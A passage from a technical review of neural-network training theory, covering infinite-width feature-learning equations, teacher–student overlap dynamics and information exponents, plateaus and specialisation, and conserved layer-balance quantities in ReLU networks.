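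Bordelon and Pehlevan derive the equations by writing the average over starting weights as an integral of exp(NS) over all kernels. For large N, the kernels at which S is stationary dominate the integral, and these kernels obey the equations above. The argument is standard in physics but not fully rigorous.

Yang and Hu had already derived the same limit rigorously, for γ₀ = 1 and discrete training steps, using a method called Tensor Programs. The method expresses the whole training run as a sequence of simple operations on vectors with N coordinates: multiplying by a random matrix or its transpose, applying a function to every coordinate, and taking an average. A general theorem then gives the distribution of the coordinates as N grows. The proof conditions on the products already computed. After a Gaussian matrix has multiplied some vectors, the part of it that those products leave undetermined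 is still Gaussian and independent of everything so far. Each new multiplication therefore produces fresh Gaussian noise plus a correction from earlier uses of the same matrix. The noise and the correction are the u and A terms in another notation.

### Solving the equations

The kernels determine the distribution of neurons and the distribution determines the kernels, so Bordelon and Pehlevan alternate between the two:

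1. Guess the kernels and response functions of every layer.
2. Compute the tangent kernel from them and solve for the errors eₘ(t) over the whole of training.
3. For each layer, draw many random histories of u and r with the covariances that the current kernels prescribe.
4. Solve the two equations for each pair of histories, which gives the complete training history of one imaginary neuron.
5. Average over the imaginary neurons to get new kernels and response functions, blend these with the old ones, and go back to step 2.

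The imaginary neurons interact only through the averages. In the experiments, the new estimates had a weight of 0.6 in the blend, and about 15 rounds were enough for a network with three hidden layers.

The drawback is the size of the kernels. With P training examples and T time steps, each kernel is a PT × PT matrix. Ten examples and 100 steps require several 1,000 × 1,000 matrices for each layer. Computing time grows as the cube of PT, so doubling the number of examples multiplies it by eight. Training an actual network of width N takes time proportional to PN²T, so the theory is faster only if N is much larger than PT, which is 1,000 in this example. For 50,000 images and 1,000 steps, a single kernel would have 2.5 × 10¹⁵ entries, so the method is useful mainly for understanding small problems.

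The derivation also holds the number of examples P and the training time fixed while the width N goes to infinity. It may fail if P is comparable to N, or if the training time grows like log N.

### Linear networks need no sampling

If φ(h) = h, the equations for h and z are linear in u and r. One can treat all examples and times as one long list and solve by matrix algebra. With the memory and response terms collected in two matrices C and D, the equations become h = u + γ₀Cg and g = r + γ₀Dh, so

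h = (I − γ₀²CD)⁻¹ (u + γ₀Cr).

Since u and r are independent and have known covariances, the covariance of h follows directly. The kernels then obey algebraic equations that can be solved without sampling neurons, usually in five to ten rounds of repeated substitution.

With one hidden layer and training inputs that are perpendicular and of length one, the whole problem reduces to a single equation. Let y be the length of the list of labels and e the length of the list of errors. Then

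de/dt = −2 √(1 + γ₀²(y − e)²) e.

When γ₀ = 0, the error decays as e^(−2t). For larger γ₀, training speeds up as the network fits the labels. With y = 1, the error falls to 1 per cent of its starting value in 2.3 units of time when γ₀ = 0 and in 0.97 units when γ₀ = 3. The hidden kernel starts as the identity matrix. Feature learning amplifies it only in the direction of the labels, where it ends at √(1 + γ₀²y²), or about 3.2 when γ₀ = 3 and y = 1.

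### Comparison with trained networks and simpler theories

Bordelon and Pehlevan tested the full theory on a tanh network with three hidden layers of 2,500 neurons, trained on ten CIFAR-10 images. The predictions matched the loss curves, the distributions of pre-activations before and after training, and the kernels of every layer. When they varied the width, the predicted and measured kernels agreed almost perfectly at widths of about 500 or more. In a ReLU network with one hidden layer, the trained pre-activations stayed roughly Gaussian for small γ₀ but became lopsided and heavy-tailed for large γ₀, as predicted. A later section covers larger image networks and the size of the deviations from the theory.

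A training set of only ten images is enough to distinguish the theory from simpler approximations. The comparison used a linear network with five hidden layers of 1,000 neurons, 100 examples and γ₀ = 1. The approximations all agree with the full theory when γ₀ = 0, but none of them matched the true loss curve in this test.

The crudest approximation keeps the tangent kernel constant. A better one lets the kernels change but sets A and B to zero, which amounts to using independent random matrices for the forward and backward passes. Schoenholz and colleagues made the same assumption for untrained networks, where it worked well. During training, this approximation is accurate early on but later underestimates how much the features change, because it leaves out the effect of using the same matrices in both passes.

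Another approach expands the solution in powers of γ₀. To lowest order, the relative change in the tangent kernel is proportional to γ₀²L, so deeper networks learn more features at the same γ₀. The expansion fails when γ₀ or the depth is large. In the one-equation example above, the series for the training time converges only if γ₀ is less than 1/y.

### Which starting statistics enter

Each layer's weights can have their own starting variance. In the equations, the variance σ² of the weights between two hidden layers multiplies both the covariances of the random terms u and r that pass through those weights and the corresponding response terms A and B. The relative widths of the layers also matter. For example, a layer four times as wide as the others behaves as if γ₀ were half as large.

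Bordelon and Pehlevan assume Gaussian weights, so their derivation cannot show that other distributions give the same result, but the loop argument suggests why they should. Weights between two wide layers enter only through sums of N randomly signed terms, which become Gaussian by the central limit theorem, and through the average of Wᵢⱼ², which is the variance. For 1,000 neurons and weights of variance one, this average is exactly 1 for coin-flip weights and typically within about 0.045 of 1 for Gaussian ones. Higher moments of the weights come with further powers of 1/√N and disappear in the wide limit.

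Yang's original Tensor Programs theorems also required Gaussian matrices, but Golikov and Yang (2022) extended them in *Non-Gaussian Tensor Programs* to general non-Gaussian weights, including the uniform and truncated Gaussian distributions common in practice. For the weights between wide layers, universality therefore holds throughout training, even when the features move.

The argument does not cover the first and last layers of the network. As in an untrained network, each neuron in the first hidden layer sums over only the d components of the input, so the full distribution of its weights can matter.

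Each neuron i in the last hidden layer has a single readout weight aᵢ. Its starting feedback is just that weight, not a sum over many weights, so it keeps the shape of the weight's distribution. When the features stay fixed, only the variance of the readout weights matters, because the tangent kernel contains the average of aᵢ². If the features move, aᵢ affects the neuron's whole nonlinear path, which is why two readout distributions with equal variances led to different functions in the previous section's example.

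The distribution of the starting first-layer weights affects the layers above only through the averages Φ and A of the first hidden layer, and the distribution of the starting readout weights affects the layers below only through the averages G and B of the last hidden layer. In a deep linear network, only the variances of these two distributions affect the other layers, because the algebraic equations contain only covariances.

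Universality also requires independent starting weights. Orthogonal starting matrices give the same Gaussian-process limit before training, but can behave differently once training multiplies a signal by both a matrix and its transpose. This returns the original signal exactly if the matrix is orthogonal, but adds random noise of about the same size as the signal if the weights are independent. The equations above include that noise, so they do not generally apply to orthogonal starting weights.

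### Weight decay and pretrained weights

Weight decay, which shrinks every weight at a constant relative rate λ during training, changes how long the starting weights matter. In the equations of Bordelon and Pehlevan, it multiplies the direct contribution of the starting weights, χ, by e^(−λt), and old updates fade at the same rate. A ReLU network without biases that settles down under weight decay ends at

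f(x) = K(x,X) (K + λ(L+1)I)⁻¹ y,

where K is the tangent kernel at the end of training. The starting function has dropped out, and the starting weights can matter only through the final kernel. In the fixed-feature limit, the kernel itself decays to zero and so does the function. With a large enough γ₀, the network can instead keep rebuilding its features and settle at a useful solution.

The theory can also cover fine-tuning, even though pretrained weights are not independent random numbers, because pretraining itself usually starts from random weights. One can treat both stages as a single run in which the training examples change partway through. The memory terms then include the pretraining examples, whose effect on a new input depends on how much its features resemble the features those examples had during pretraining. *Transfer Learning in Infinite Width Feature Learning Networks* (Lauditi,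 Bordelon and Pehlevan, 2025) develops a theory of this kind, in which the final kernels depend on the data and labels of both tasks.

### Dividing by N at every layer

The theory above divides by √N between hidden layers and by N only at the output. Several groups studied what looks like a more natural extension of the one-hidden-layer model, which divides by N in every layer after the first:

h^(ℓ+1) = (1/N) W^ℓ φ(h^ℓ).

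The weights still start at order one. With suitably larger learning rates, each weight can now move by a finite fraction of its starting size. But dividing by N turns the weighted sum into an average, which removes the random differences between neurons that dividing by √N preserves.

In a network with four hidden layers and no biases, for example, the initial pre-activation of neuron i in the second hidden layer is the average of Wᵢⱼφ(hⱼ) over the first layer. The weights are independent of the hⱼ, so for large N this tends to the mean weight times the mean activity, which is the same for every i. By the same argument, all neurons in the third layer have the same pre-activation. The feedback to a neuron in the third layer is an average over the fourth, and is also the same for every neuron. The same is true of the feedback to the second layer.

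The update to the weight between neuron j in the second layer and neuron i in the third is proportional to gᵢφ(hⱼ). Since gᵢ is the same for every i and φ(hⱼ) is the same for every j, all N² weights shift by the same amount. After the step, every weight is its independent starting value plus a common constant, so the same argument applies at every later step.

Nguyen and Pham prove this for independent starting weights and constant starting biases. In the wide limit of a network with at least three hidden layers, all neurons within each hidden layer except the first and last compute the same function. With at least four hidden layers and no regularisation, the weights between two such layers all shift by the same amount, so a 10,000 × 10,000 weight matrix effectively has one adjustable number. Neurons in the first and last hidden layers can differ because they have their own first-layer weights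 and readout weights, respectively. If the starting biases vary, neurons with different biases can also behave differently.

Hajjar, Chizat and Giraud (2021), in *Training Integrable Parameterizations of Deep Neural Networks in the Infinite-Width Limit*, prove that the common shift is zero when the starting weights have mean zero, as they usually do. With three or more hidden layers, a smooth activation that is zero at zero, and the learning rates usual for this scaling, the output in the wide limit is zero at the start and stays zero at every training step. Each matrix of mean-zero weights shrinks a signal by a factor of √N, both forwards and backwards. With three hidden layers of 10,000 neurons, the feedback that reaches the first layer is about 10,000 times too small to change its features by a finite amount. The proof excludes ReLU, but numerical experiments suggest that ReLU networks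 behave the same way.

Giving the weights a non-zero mean restores the signal but not the differences between neurons. Hajjar and colleagues find the same collapse as Nguyen and Pham, with a common shift that is no longer zero, and their experiments show that it harms learning. So the variance of the middle weights matters when one divides by √N, where the mean is assumed to be zero, but only the mean matters when one divides by N, because the effect of the variance averages out.

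### Ways around the collapse

Nguyen and Pham avoid the collapse by starting from correlated weights. They give every neuron a random label and set the weight between two neurons to a fixed function of their labels. Weights that share a neuron are then related, and averages over them can differ from one neuron to the next. The function must be varied enough that a middle-layer neuron's lists of incoming and outgoing weights can together come arbitrarily close to any pair of lists, a condition they call bidirectional diversity.

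Training preserves this property for any finite time. The proof runs the training equations backwards to show that every possible later state of a neuron comes from some starting state, much as in Chizat and Bach's argument, where training can stretch the distribution of neurons but not tear it. If the weights also converge in a suitable sense and the activations are bounded, like tanh, the loss tends to its lowest possible value at any depth. Depth itself therefore does not prevent training from reaching the lowest loss, but people do not start networks this way in practice, and the theorem does not bound the training time.

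Changing the architecture can have the same effect. Nguyen and Pham describe work by Fang and colleagues in which a skip connection carries the first layer's output directly to the second-to-last layer, so the variety among first-layer neurons bypasses the middle layers.

Hajjar and colleagues keep ordinary independent weights but make the first training step much larger. For a ReLU network with three hidden layers of 10,000 neurons, their rule makes the first step's learning rate 100 times the later rate in the middle layers and 10,000 times the later rate in the first and last layers. The large step amplifies the small random differences that the averaging almost removed. The learning rates must drop immediately after this step, because the signals have then reached their normal size and more steps that large would make the pre-activations explode. Their theorem covers smoother relatives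 of ReLU, such as its square, and the method also worked for ReLU in their experiments.

This procedure is nearly the same as the maximal-update scaling. Up to a constant, both produce the same first update. After that, the starting weights of the middle layers still contribute a finite amount in the maximal-update network, but only at order 1/√N in the network trained with the large first step. In the wide limit, the latter is therefore equivalent to a maximal-update network whose middle-layer starting weights are removed after one step, leaving only the first update. Those random weights affect the learned function only through that update, which also depends on the first batch of examples. Neither version was clearly better in the experiments, so keeping the random middle weights does not seem to have mattered much for the tasks tested.

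## High-dimensional inputs: overlaps between learned and target directions

The theories above let the number of neurons go to infinity. Another reduction, for a student network that learns from a teacher network, keeps the number of neurons small and lets the number of inputs, d, go to infinity instead. It replaces each neuron's d incoming weights with a few inner products, which measure how closely the student's neurons point in the teacher's directions.

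### Why the error depends only on overlaps

Suppose that each input x has d independent standard normal components. The teacher has m neurons with fixed weight vectors w*ₙ, and the student has k neurons with weight vectors wᵢ. All outgoing weights stay fixed at 1, so that

y = Σₙ φ(h*ₙ) and f(x) = Σᵢ φ(hᵢ), with h*ₙ = w*ₙ·x/√d and hᵢ = wᵢ·x/√d.

The student's error on new inputs is ½⟨(y − f(x))²⟩. The input affects it only through the k + m pre-activations. Each of these is a weighted sum of the same Gaussian numbers, so together they are jointly Gaussian with mean zero, and their covariances determine everything else about them. The covariances are the overlaps

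Qᵢⱼ = wᵢ·wⱼ/d, Rᵢₙ = wᵢ·w*ₙ/d and Tₙₗ = w*ₙ·w*ₗ/d.

An average over d input components has become an average over k + m variables. For φ(h) = erf(h/√2), an S-shaped curve much like tanh, one can even do the integrals by hand:

⟨φ(hᵢ)φ(hⱼ)⟩ = (2/π) arcsin[Qᵢⱼ/√((1 + Qᵢᵢ)(1 + Qⱼⱼ))].

With one neuron in each network and Q = T = 1, the error is 1/3 − (2/π) arcsin(R/2). It falls from 0.33 at R = 0 to 0.17 at R = 0.5 and to zero at R = 1.

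Two students with the same overlaps have the same error, but they can compute different functions because the parts of their weight vectors outside the teacher's directions can differ. They must compute the same function only if the error is zero.

### The Saad–Solla equations

The remaining step is to show that the overlaps determine their own future. This requires online learning, in which every training step uses a fresh example. A fresh input is independent of the current weights, so the pre-activations are still Gaussian. With e = y − f(x) and learning rate η, one step of gradient descent adds (η/√d) e φ′(hᵢ) x to wᵢ. Taking the inner product with w*ₙ/d shows that Rᵢₙ changes by

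(η/d) e φ′(hᵢ) h*ₙ.

Each step moves the overlap by only about 1/d, so a finite change takes about d steps, and over that many steps the randomness of the examples averages out. If time t is the number of examples divided by d, the result is

dRᵢₙ/dt = η⟨e φ′(hᵢ) h*ₙ⟩,

dQᵢⱼ/dt = η⟨e φ′(hᵢ) hⱼ⟩ + η⟨e φ′(hⱼ) hᵢ⟩ + η²⟨e² φ′(hᵢ)φ′(hⱼ)⟩.

The averages are over k + m Gaussian variables with covariances Q, R and T, so the equations are closed. Saad and Solla (1995), in *Dynamics of On-Line Gradient Descent Learning for Multilayer Neural Networks*, used such equations to study the effect of the learning rate, which comes from the η² term and has no counterpart in gradient flow. Each step adds a vector in a mostly random direction to wᵢ, which makes wᵢ slightly longer. Over d steps, where d is the input dimension, these increases add up to a finite amount.

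For a linear student and teacher with one neuron each and T = 1, the equations reduce to dR/dt = η(1 − R) and dQ/dt = 2η(R − Q) + η²(1 − 2R + Q). The error E = ½(1 − 2R + Q) then obeys

dE/dt = −(2η − η²)E.

Learning is fastest at η = 1, and above η = 2 the error grows. Gradient flow would wrongly predict that a larger η always helps.

Saad and Solla, in *On-Line Learning in Multilayer Neural Networks*, note that the method becomes exact as the number of inputs increases. The later proof by Goldt and colleagues requires a bounded activation with bounded first and second derivatives, which allows erf and tanh but not ReLU. In their 784-input experiment from the first section, the equations tracked 26 changing overlaps, and the error calculated from them closely matched that of a single training run.

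If the starting weights are independent with mean zero and variance σ², then for large d every Qᵢᵢ starts at σ² and all the student's other overlaps start at zero, because each overlap averages over the d inputs. The variance is therefore the only property of the starting distribution that affects training in the limit, even though the features move. In a wide network with few inputs, the shape of the whole density can matter. The averaging does not apply to the outgoing weights, if one trains those too, because there are only k of them and each starting value enters the equations separately.

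The short list of overlaps also depends on the inputs having the same variance in every direction. If the variance differs between directions, with covariance matrix Σ, the relevant overlap is wᵢ·Σw*ₙ. Its rate of change involves wᵢ·Σ²w*ₙ, whose rate of change involves Σ³, and so on. *Modelling the influence of data structure on learning in neural networks* (2019) uses a model of such inputs called the hidden manifold model, and closes the equations by following a density that gives the contribution to each overlap from directions of each variance.

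### When summary statistics close

Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath (2022), in *High-Dimensional Limit Theorems for SGD*, give a condition that covers many other models. Let θ be the list of all trainable weights, u(θ) a summary statistic and δ the step size. To leading order, one step of stochastic gradient descent changes u on average by δ times

−∇Φ·∇u + (δ/2) Σ V_ab ∂²u/∂θ_a∂θ_b,

where Φ is the expected loss, V is the covariance matrix of the gradient noise, and the sum runs over all pairs of weights. A fixed number of statistics closes if, as d grows, this expression approaches a function of those statistics alone. The approach must be uniform over all weights for which the statistics stay bounded. The covariance of the random part of the change must also approach a function of the statistics, and some regularity conditions must keep higher-order terms small. The statistics then follow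 an ordinary differential equation, or a stochastic one if the random part survives.

One can start with the quantity of interest, such as the loss, work out its average change, and add each new quantity that appears, repeating until no new ones do. The second term in the expression generalizes the η² term above. If the step size is small enough, this term vanishes and the statistics follow gradient flow on the expected loss. At a critical scaling of the step size, often 1/d, it stays finite and can create new fixed points.

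Closed equations do not guarantee a unique outcome. Ben Arous and colleagues applied their theorem to a noisy version of XOR, in which two opposite clusters of points form one class and two other opposite clusters form the other. Their network of four hidden neurons needs 22 summary statistics. From Gaussian starting weights, it settles on a poor classifier with probability 29/32. The number comes from a simple count. Each neuron aligns with one of the four cluster centres, depending on the random sign of its outgoing weight and on the direction in which its tiny overlap first grows. The network succeeds only if the four neurons choose four different centres, which happens with probability 4!/4⁴ = 3/32. Ben Arous and colleagues also prove that the failure probability goes to zero as the hidden layer gets wider. (A later section covers tasks such as modular arithmetic in which the draw of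 the weights selects among several good solutions.)

### How the starting overlap sets the timetable

Two independent random directions in d dimensions have an overlap of about 1/√d, or 0.01 for d = 10,000. In the limit of infinite d the overlap is zero, which for many targets is a fixed point of the closed equations, so they predict that the student never learns. A real student does learn, because d is finite and its initial overlap is slightly different from zero.

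Suppose that a small overlap grows exponentially at unit rate, so that dR/dt = R. Starting from 0.01, it reaches order one after ln 100 ≈ 4.6 units of time, which is 46,000 examples. With d inputs and a starting overlap of 1/√d, the wait is ½ ln d, which increases slowly with d and reaches 6.9 units for a million inputs. Starting with ten times the overlap shortens the wait by 2.3 units.

During this wait, the overlap depends on the random choice of examples as well as on the starting weights. Over d steps, that choice moves the overlap by about 1/√d, so near the resting point one has to multiply the overlap by √d and include the noise. In the examples of Ben Arous and colleagues, the rescaled overlap can follow an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, which is random motion plus a force proportional to the distance from zero. When that force points away from zero, the overlap escapes, but two students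 with identical starting weights can escape at different times or in opposite directions if they see different examples.

### Plateaus and symmetry breaking

When each network has several neurons, training often stalls a second time. Goldt and colleagues found a long plateau in the error, during which every student neuron has about the same overlap with every teacher neuron. Each student neuron has learned an average of the teacher's directions. The error then drops sharply as the student neurons specialise, each aligning with a single teacher neuron.

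The plateau occurs near a fixed point of the Saad–Solla equations where all the student neurons are alike. Zhou, Barbier and Goldt (2026), in *Mesoscopic learning dynamics of extensive-width neural networks*, explain that this point is unstable, so small differences between the overlaps grow exponentially. If the growth rate is κ and the difference starts at D, the plateau lasts about (1/κ) ln(1/D), so doubling D shortens it by 0.69/κ. Two student neurons that start exactly alike never separate. With a random start, D is again about 1/√d, so the plateau lengthens with the logarithm of d.

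If the student has more neurons than the teacher, the extra ones have nothing to align with. With noisy labels, erf activations and only the first layer trained, they keep picking up noise. For a small learning rate η, Goldt and colleagues calculate that the final error is proportional to (k − m) + m/√3, where k is the number of student neurons and m the number of teacher neurons. With a two-neuron teacher, a five-neuron student therefore has 3.6 times the error of a two-neuron student. When Goldt and colleagues trained both layers of linear and ReLU networks, they found that training also has fixed points with lower error, but that small random starting weights do not lead to them.

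### The information exponent

Exponential escape is a special case. To see how fast a small overlap grows in general, take one teacher neuron and one student neuron, with pre-activations of variance one and overlap R. Expand the activation as

φ(z) = Σ (μ_ℓ/ℓ!) He_ℓ(z),

where the He_ℓ are the Hermite polynomials: 1, z, z² − 1, z³ − 3z and so on. These are useful because, for two standard normal variables with correlation R, the average of He_ℓ of one times He_ℓ of the other is ℓ!R^ℓ, while polynomials of different degrees average to zero. Hence

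⟨(y − f(x))²⟩ = 2 Σ (μ_ℓ²/ℓ!)(1 − R^ℓ).

When R is small, its lowest power dominates, so the push towards the teacher is proportional to R^(p−1), where p ≥ 1 is the smallest degree at which μ_p is not zero. Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath named p the information exponent in 2021.

| Exponent p | Example of φ(z) | Growth of a small overlap | Time from 0.01 to 1 | Examples needed, up to constants |
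|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ReLU, tanh | dR/dt = 1 | 1 | d |
| 2 | z² | dR/dt = R | 4.6 | d log d |
| 3 | z³ − 3z | dR/dt = R² | 99 | d², up to logarithms |
| 4 | z⁴ − 6z² + 3 | dR/dt = R³ | 5,000 | d³, up to logarithms |

For p above 2, a power of d replaces the logarithm, because the solution of dR/dt = R^(p−1) takes a time of about d^((p−2)/2)/(p − 2) to move away from zero. The number of examples needed grows even faster, because the push is so weak at first that noise overwhelms it unless one reduces the learning rate in proportion to R^(p−2). For p = 3 and d = 10,000, this makes the learning rate about 100 times smaller and raises the number of examples from one million to about 100 million.

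The sign of the starting overlap can matter too. If p is odd and at least 3, the push is positive on both sides of zero. A student that starts with an overlap of −0.01 therefore moves towards zero, slows down and, without noise, never passes it. If p is even, overlaps of either sign grow, and the student may end up aligned with the teacher's direction or with its opposite.

The exponent p depends on the target, the distribution of the inputs, and the training procedure. Zhou and colleagues cite work showing that correlations between hidden variables in the data can lower p, and that training on the same examples more than once lets a network find directions with p above 2 much sooner. For targets with several directions, the relevant quantity is the largest jump in degree after the student has learned the easier parts. In z₁ + z₁z₂z₃, for example, the student finds z₁ quickly, and the second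 term then has only degree two in the directions still missing.

### Inputs that are not Gaussian

The derivation used Gaussian inputs, but pixels and word counts are not Gaussian. Gheissari and Jagannath (2025), in *Universality of High-Dimensional Scaling Limits of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, prove that the limiting equations are the same for other inputs with independent components and the same mean and variance, provided that no coordinate of the starting weight vectors or the teacher's vectors is too large. They require these vectors to be "coordinate-delocalised", which for vectors with a length of order one means that every coordinate is at most d^(−1/2+ζ) for some ζ below 1/8.

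A pre-activation is a sum of the inputs, weighted by the coordinates θᵢ of the weight vector. Replacing the inputs one at a time with Gaussian ones, as in the argument for untrained networks, changes averages by at most a constant times Σ|θᵢ|³. This bound is of order 1/√d when all coordinates are about 1/√d, but it is useless when even one coordinate is of order one, because the sum is then also of order one.

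The harder part of the proof is showing that training does not create large coordinates. Gheissari and Jagannath show that the average update to each coordinate is at most proportional to the largest weight already attached to that input, plus a small error. Coordinates that start small therefore grow at most exponentially, and they stay small for any number of steps proportional to d. The theorem requires a smooth loss and enough finite moments, and it covers tanh and smoothed ReLU.

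Independent random starting weights meet the condition when d is large. At d = 10,000, the limit for ζ = 1/8 is 0.032, but the largest coordinate of a random Gaussian vector of length one is typically about 0.04, so the threshold should not be taken literally at that size. Starting weights concentrated on a few inputs do not meet the condition.

### Equal overlaps, different learning

This problem arises in phase retrieval, where the task is to recover a vector θ* from the squares of its inner products with random inputs, as when a detector records the intensity of light but not its phase. The student is f(x) = (θ·x)², and the teacher's vector is θ* = (1, 1, …, 1)/√d.

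A starting weight vector can be localised, with θ = (1, 0, …, 0), or spread out, with coordinates of size 1/√d and alternating signs. Both vectors have length one and, in the high-dimensional limit, zero overlap with the teacher, so their summary statistics are equal. With Gaussian inputs, training also proceeds the same way from both, because the input distribution is the same in every direction.

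Training initially shrinks the student's weight vector at a rate proportional to

⟨(θ·x)⁴⟩ − ⟨(θ·x)²(θ*·x)²⟩.

For the spread-out start, θ·x is nearly Gaussian whatever the distribution of the individual inputs, so the expression is 3 − 1 = 2. For the localised start, θ·x is the first input x₁, and the expression becomes ⟨x₁⁴⟩ − 1. This is 2 for Gaussian inputs, 0.8 for uniform inputs of variance one, and 0 for inputs that are +1 or −1 with equal chance. With these ±1 inputs, only the student with the spread-out start has a weight vector that begins to shrink at once.

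Gheissari and Jagannath prove that, for the localised start, the limiting path differs from the Gaussian one whenever ⟨x₁⁴⟩ is not 3, except possibly at one learning rate, where the extra term from the step size might cancel the difference. The limiting path can therefore depend on how the starting weights are spread over the individual inputs, as well as on the lengths and overlaps of the starting vectors.

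Even with a spread-out start, the Gaussian equations can be wrong near a resting point. If the inputs are skewed, replacing a pre-activation by a Gaussian gives an error of about 1/√d. This error disappears from the limiting equations, but it becomes finite when we rescale by √d to study the dynamics near zero overlap. Gheissari and Jagannath work this out for φ(z) = He₃(z) + He₂(z), which has information exponent 2. At exactly zero overlap, Gaussian inputs give no push, while skewed inputs give a constant push proportional to their third moment and about as large as the push from a typical starting overlap. The skew can therefore change how soon the student escapes, although the equations for the later, faster stage are the same.

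### Networks whose width grows with the input

If the number of neurons k grows in proportion to d, the overlaps are no longer a short list, because there are k² between student and teacher alone, or a million for k = 1,000. The density of neurons from the theory of one wide hidden layer does not help much either, because it is defined on a space whose dimension grows with d.

Zhou and colleagues study this case for a student and a teacher of equal width, each with its output divided by √k. The inputs are Gaussian and fresh at every step, and all starting weights are independent with variance one. After each step they rescale the student's weights to keep their average square at one. Instead of individual overlaps they follow averages of powers. Let B_ℓ be the sum of Rᵢₙ^ℓ over all pairs of a student and a teacher neuron, divided by k, and let A_ℓ and C_ℓ be the same quantities within the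 teacher and within the student. The Hermite formula above then gives

⟨(y − f(x))²⟩ = Σ (μ_ℓ²/ℓ!)(A_ℓ − 2B_ℓ + C_ℓ).

Training reduces the terms of this sum roughly in order, so the student learns the linear part of the teacher's function first. Each step raises B₁ by (2ημ₁²/d)(A₁ − B₁), so learning the linear part takes on the order of d/η steps. The quadratic part takes about d²/η steps. With d = 100 and η = 0.1, these are 1,000 and 100,000 steps, up to constants.

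The equations for the linear part close by themselves. For the quadratic part, Zhou and colleagues assume that any small group of overlaps is jointly Gaussian, apart from each neuron's overlap with itself. The first two averages then determine all the others that enter at leading order, so B₂ and C₂ obey two closed equations. This "Gaussian closure" is an unproven approximation, but it agreed closely with simulated networks of 400 neurons and 100 inputs until the loss reached a plateau. For an activation with no terms above the second degree, it remained accurate until the loss reached zero. Activations such as tanh have no quadratic term, so training with them lacks this stage.

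For independent starting weights, these averages start at nearly the same values in every draw, so the draw has little effect on the loss up to the plateau. At the plateau, the student and teacher have the same best quadratic approximation. Their weight vectors have the same sum, and WᵀW = W*ᵀW*, where the rows of W and W* are the student's and teacher's weight vectors. It follows that W = OW* for some orthogonal matrix O. Each student neuron is a mixture of all the teacher's neurons, with overlaps of only about 1/√k, so the student has not found any individual teacher neuron.

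### How long specialisation takes

The student can improve further only if its individual neurons align with individual teacher neurons. A few overlaps then become much larger than the rest, so the overlaps are no longer Gaussian and the closure fails. Zhou and colleagues have no small set of equations for this stage when training starts from random weights, but they can estimate when the stage begins.

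The time depends on the specialisation exponent r, the smallest degree of at least 3 at which the activation has a non-zero Hermite coefficient. It is 3 for tanh and 4 for ReLU. The linear and quadratic parts no longer contribute to the average push, so an overlap ω grows at a rate proportional to

ηε²ω^(r−1)/(kd), where ε² = μ_r²/r!.

This is the growth law set by the information exponent, slowed by an extra factor of k because each neuron contributes only a small part of the output. The starting overlap is also different because each student neuron can align with any of k teacher neurons. The largest of its k overlaps is about √(log k/k) at the beginning of the plateau, somewhat above the typical 1/√k.

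At a fixed learning rate, specialisation therefore takes a number of steps of order k^(1+r/2)/(log k)^((r−2)/2). As before, however, noise limits the learning rate, here to about (log k/k)^((r−2)/2). At the largest rate the noise allows, the time is of order

k^r/(log k)^(r−2).

Doubling both the width and the number of inputs makes the wait 8 times as long for tanh and 16 times as long for ReLU, ignoring the logarithm.

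Zhou and colleagues tested the formula for a fixed learning rate, with η = 0.1, r from 3 to 6 and up to 560 neurons and inputs. Although they did not reduce the learning rate for larger networks, the measured times closely followed the noise-free prediction. They did not test the k^r formula in this experiment. The derivation assumes that other overlaps do not cancel the growth of the leading one, an assumption they checked only numerically.

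### Quadratic shielding

Zhou and colleagues attribute the surprisingly weak effect of noise to what the student has already learned. On the plateau, the remaining error comes from the degree-r term and is proportional to ε. The gradient for a single example is this error times the slope of the activation, which still includes the linear and quadratic terms. The noise variance is therefore proportional to ε², which would be large compared with the useful part of the gradient.

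But most of this noise disturbs the linear and quadratic parts of the student's function. Training corrects these errors in about d²/η steps, long before specialisation. Only noise that leaves those parts unchanged can build up, and its variance is proportional to ε⁴. Zhou and colleagues call this quadratic shielding. For ReLU, they estimate that it allows a learning rate about 75 times higher and shortens the wait by the same factor, without changing the power of k.

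The estimate assumes that the weights always stay close to the set where the student's linear and quadratic parts match the teacher's. A test of this assumption used 16 students, each with 100 neurons and 100 inputs, trained from the same starting weights on different sequences of examples. Over short times, the students' overlaps spread apart at a rate proportional to ε². Over times longer than the correction takes, the rate was proportional to ε⁴, as predicted.

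### What the start decides after the plateau

The sign of an initial overlap can persist through training. ReLU's Hermite expansion has only even terms above the linear one, so once the student has learned the linear part, pointing in the opposite direction to a teacher neuron reduces the loss as much as pointing in the same direction. In the simulations, the starting weights set the signs of the largest overlaps, and the ReLU neurons kept a mixture of both signs after specialising. With fixed outgoing weights, such a student cannot reproduce the teacher exactly. The fractions of aligned and opposed neurons depend on the starting weights and the path of training. Students with tanh or ELU (a smooth relative of ReLU) avoid this problem because their odd higher-order terms favour the correct sign. Some tanh neurons temporarily point in opposite directions and cancel each other's output, but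 they eventually align correctly.

Starting the student close to the teacher avoids the difficult transition. Zhou and colleagues set each student neuron to a matching teacher neuron plus random noise half as large, which gives a starting overlap of about 0.9. They then needed only five statistics to predict all of training for an ELU network with 200 neurons and 50 inputs: the four changing averages of degree one and two, and the average overlap between matched neurons.

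## The balance between layers and other quantities that training conserves

In ReLU and linear networks, some combinations of the weights stay exactly constant under gradient flow, while overlaps, kernels and densities all change during training. The starting values of these combinations can affect how fast a network learns and which function it learns.

### One constant for each neuron

Take a hidden neuron with outgoing weight a and incoming weights w, and let e = y − f(x) be the error. The gradient-flow equations of the first section give

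d(a²)/dt = 2⟨e a φ(w·x)⟩ and d|w|²/dt = 2⟨e a φ′(w·x) w·x⟩.

If the activation is linear or ReLU, φ′(z)z equals φ(z), so the two right-hand sides are the same and

λ = a² − |w|²

does not change. This number is the neuron's balance, and a neuron with λ = 0 is balanced. Azulay, Moroshko and colleagues (2021), in *On the Implicit Bias of Initialization Shape*, credit the result to Du and colleagues (2018). It holds for any data and any labels. It fails for tanh, because φ′(z)z and φ(z) then differ.

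The law comes from a symmetry. Multiplying a by a positive number c and dividing w by c leaves the neuron's output unchanged, so the loss L doesn't change either. Setting the derivative of L with respect to c to zero at c = 1 gives a ∂L/∂a = w·∂L/∂w, so a² and |w|² change at the same rate under gradient flow. *Conservation Law Breaking at the Edge of Stability* (2026) applies the same argument to whole layers of a deep ReLU network without biases, where the sum of squared weights in one layer minus the sum in the next stays constant.

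Noether's theorem in physics also links symmetries to conserved quantities, such as momentum and energy. *Noether's Learning Dynamics* (2021) derives the gradient-flow laws from that theorem by treating training as motion with very strong friction.

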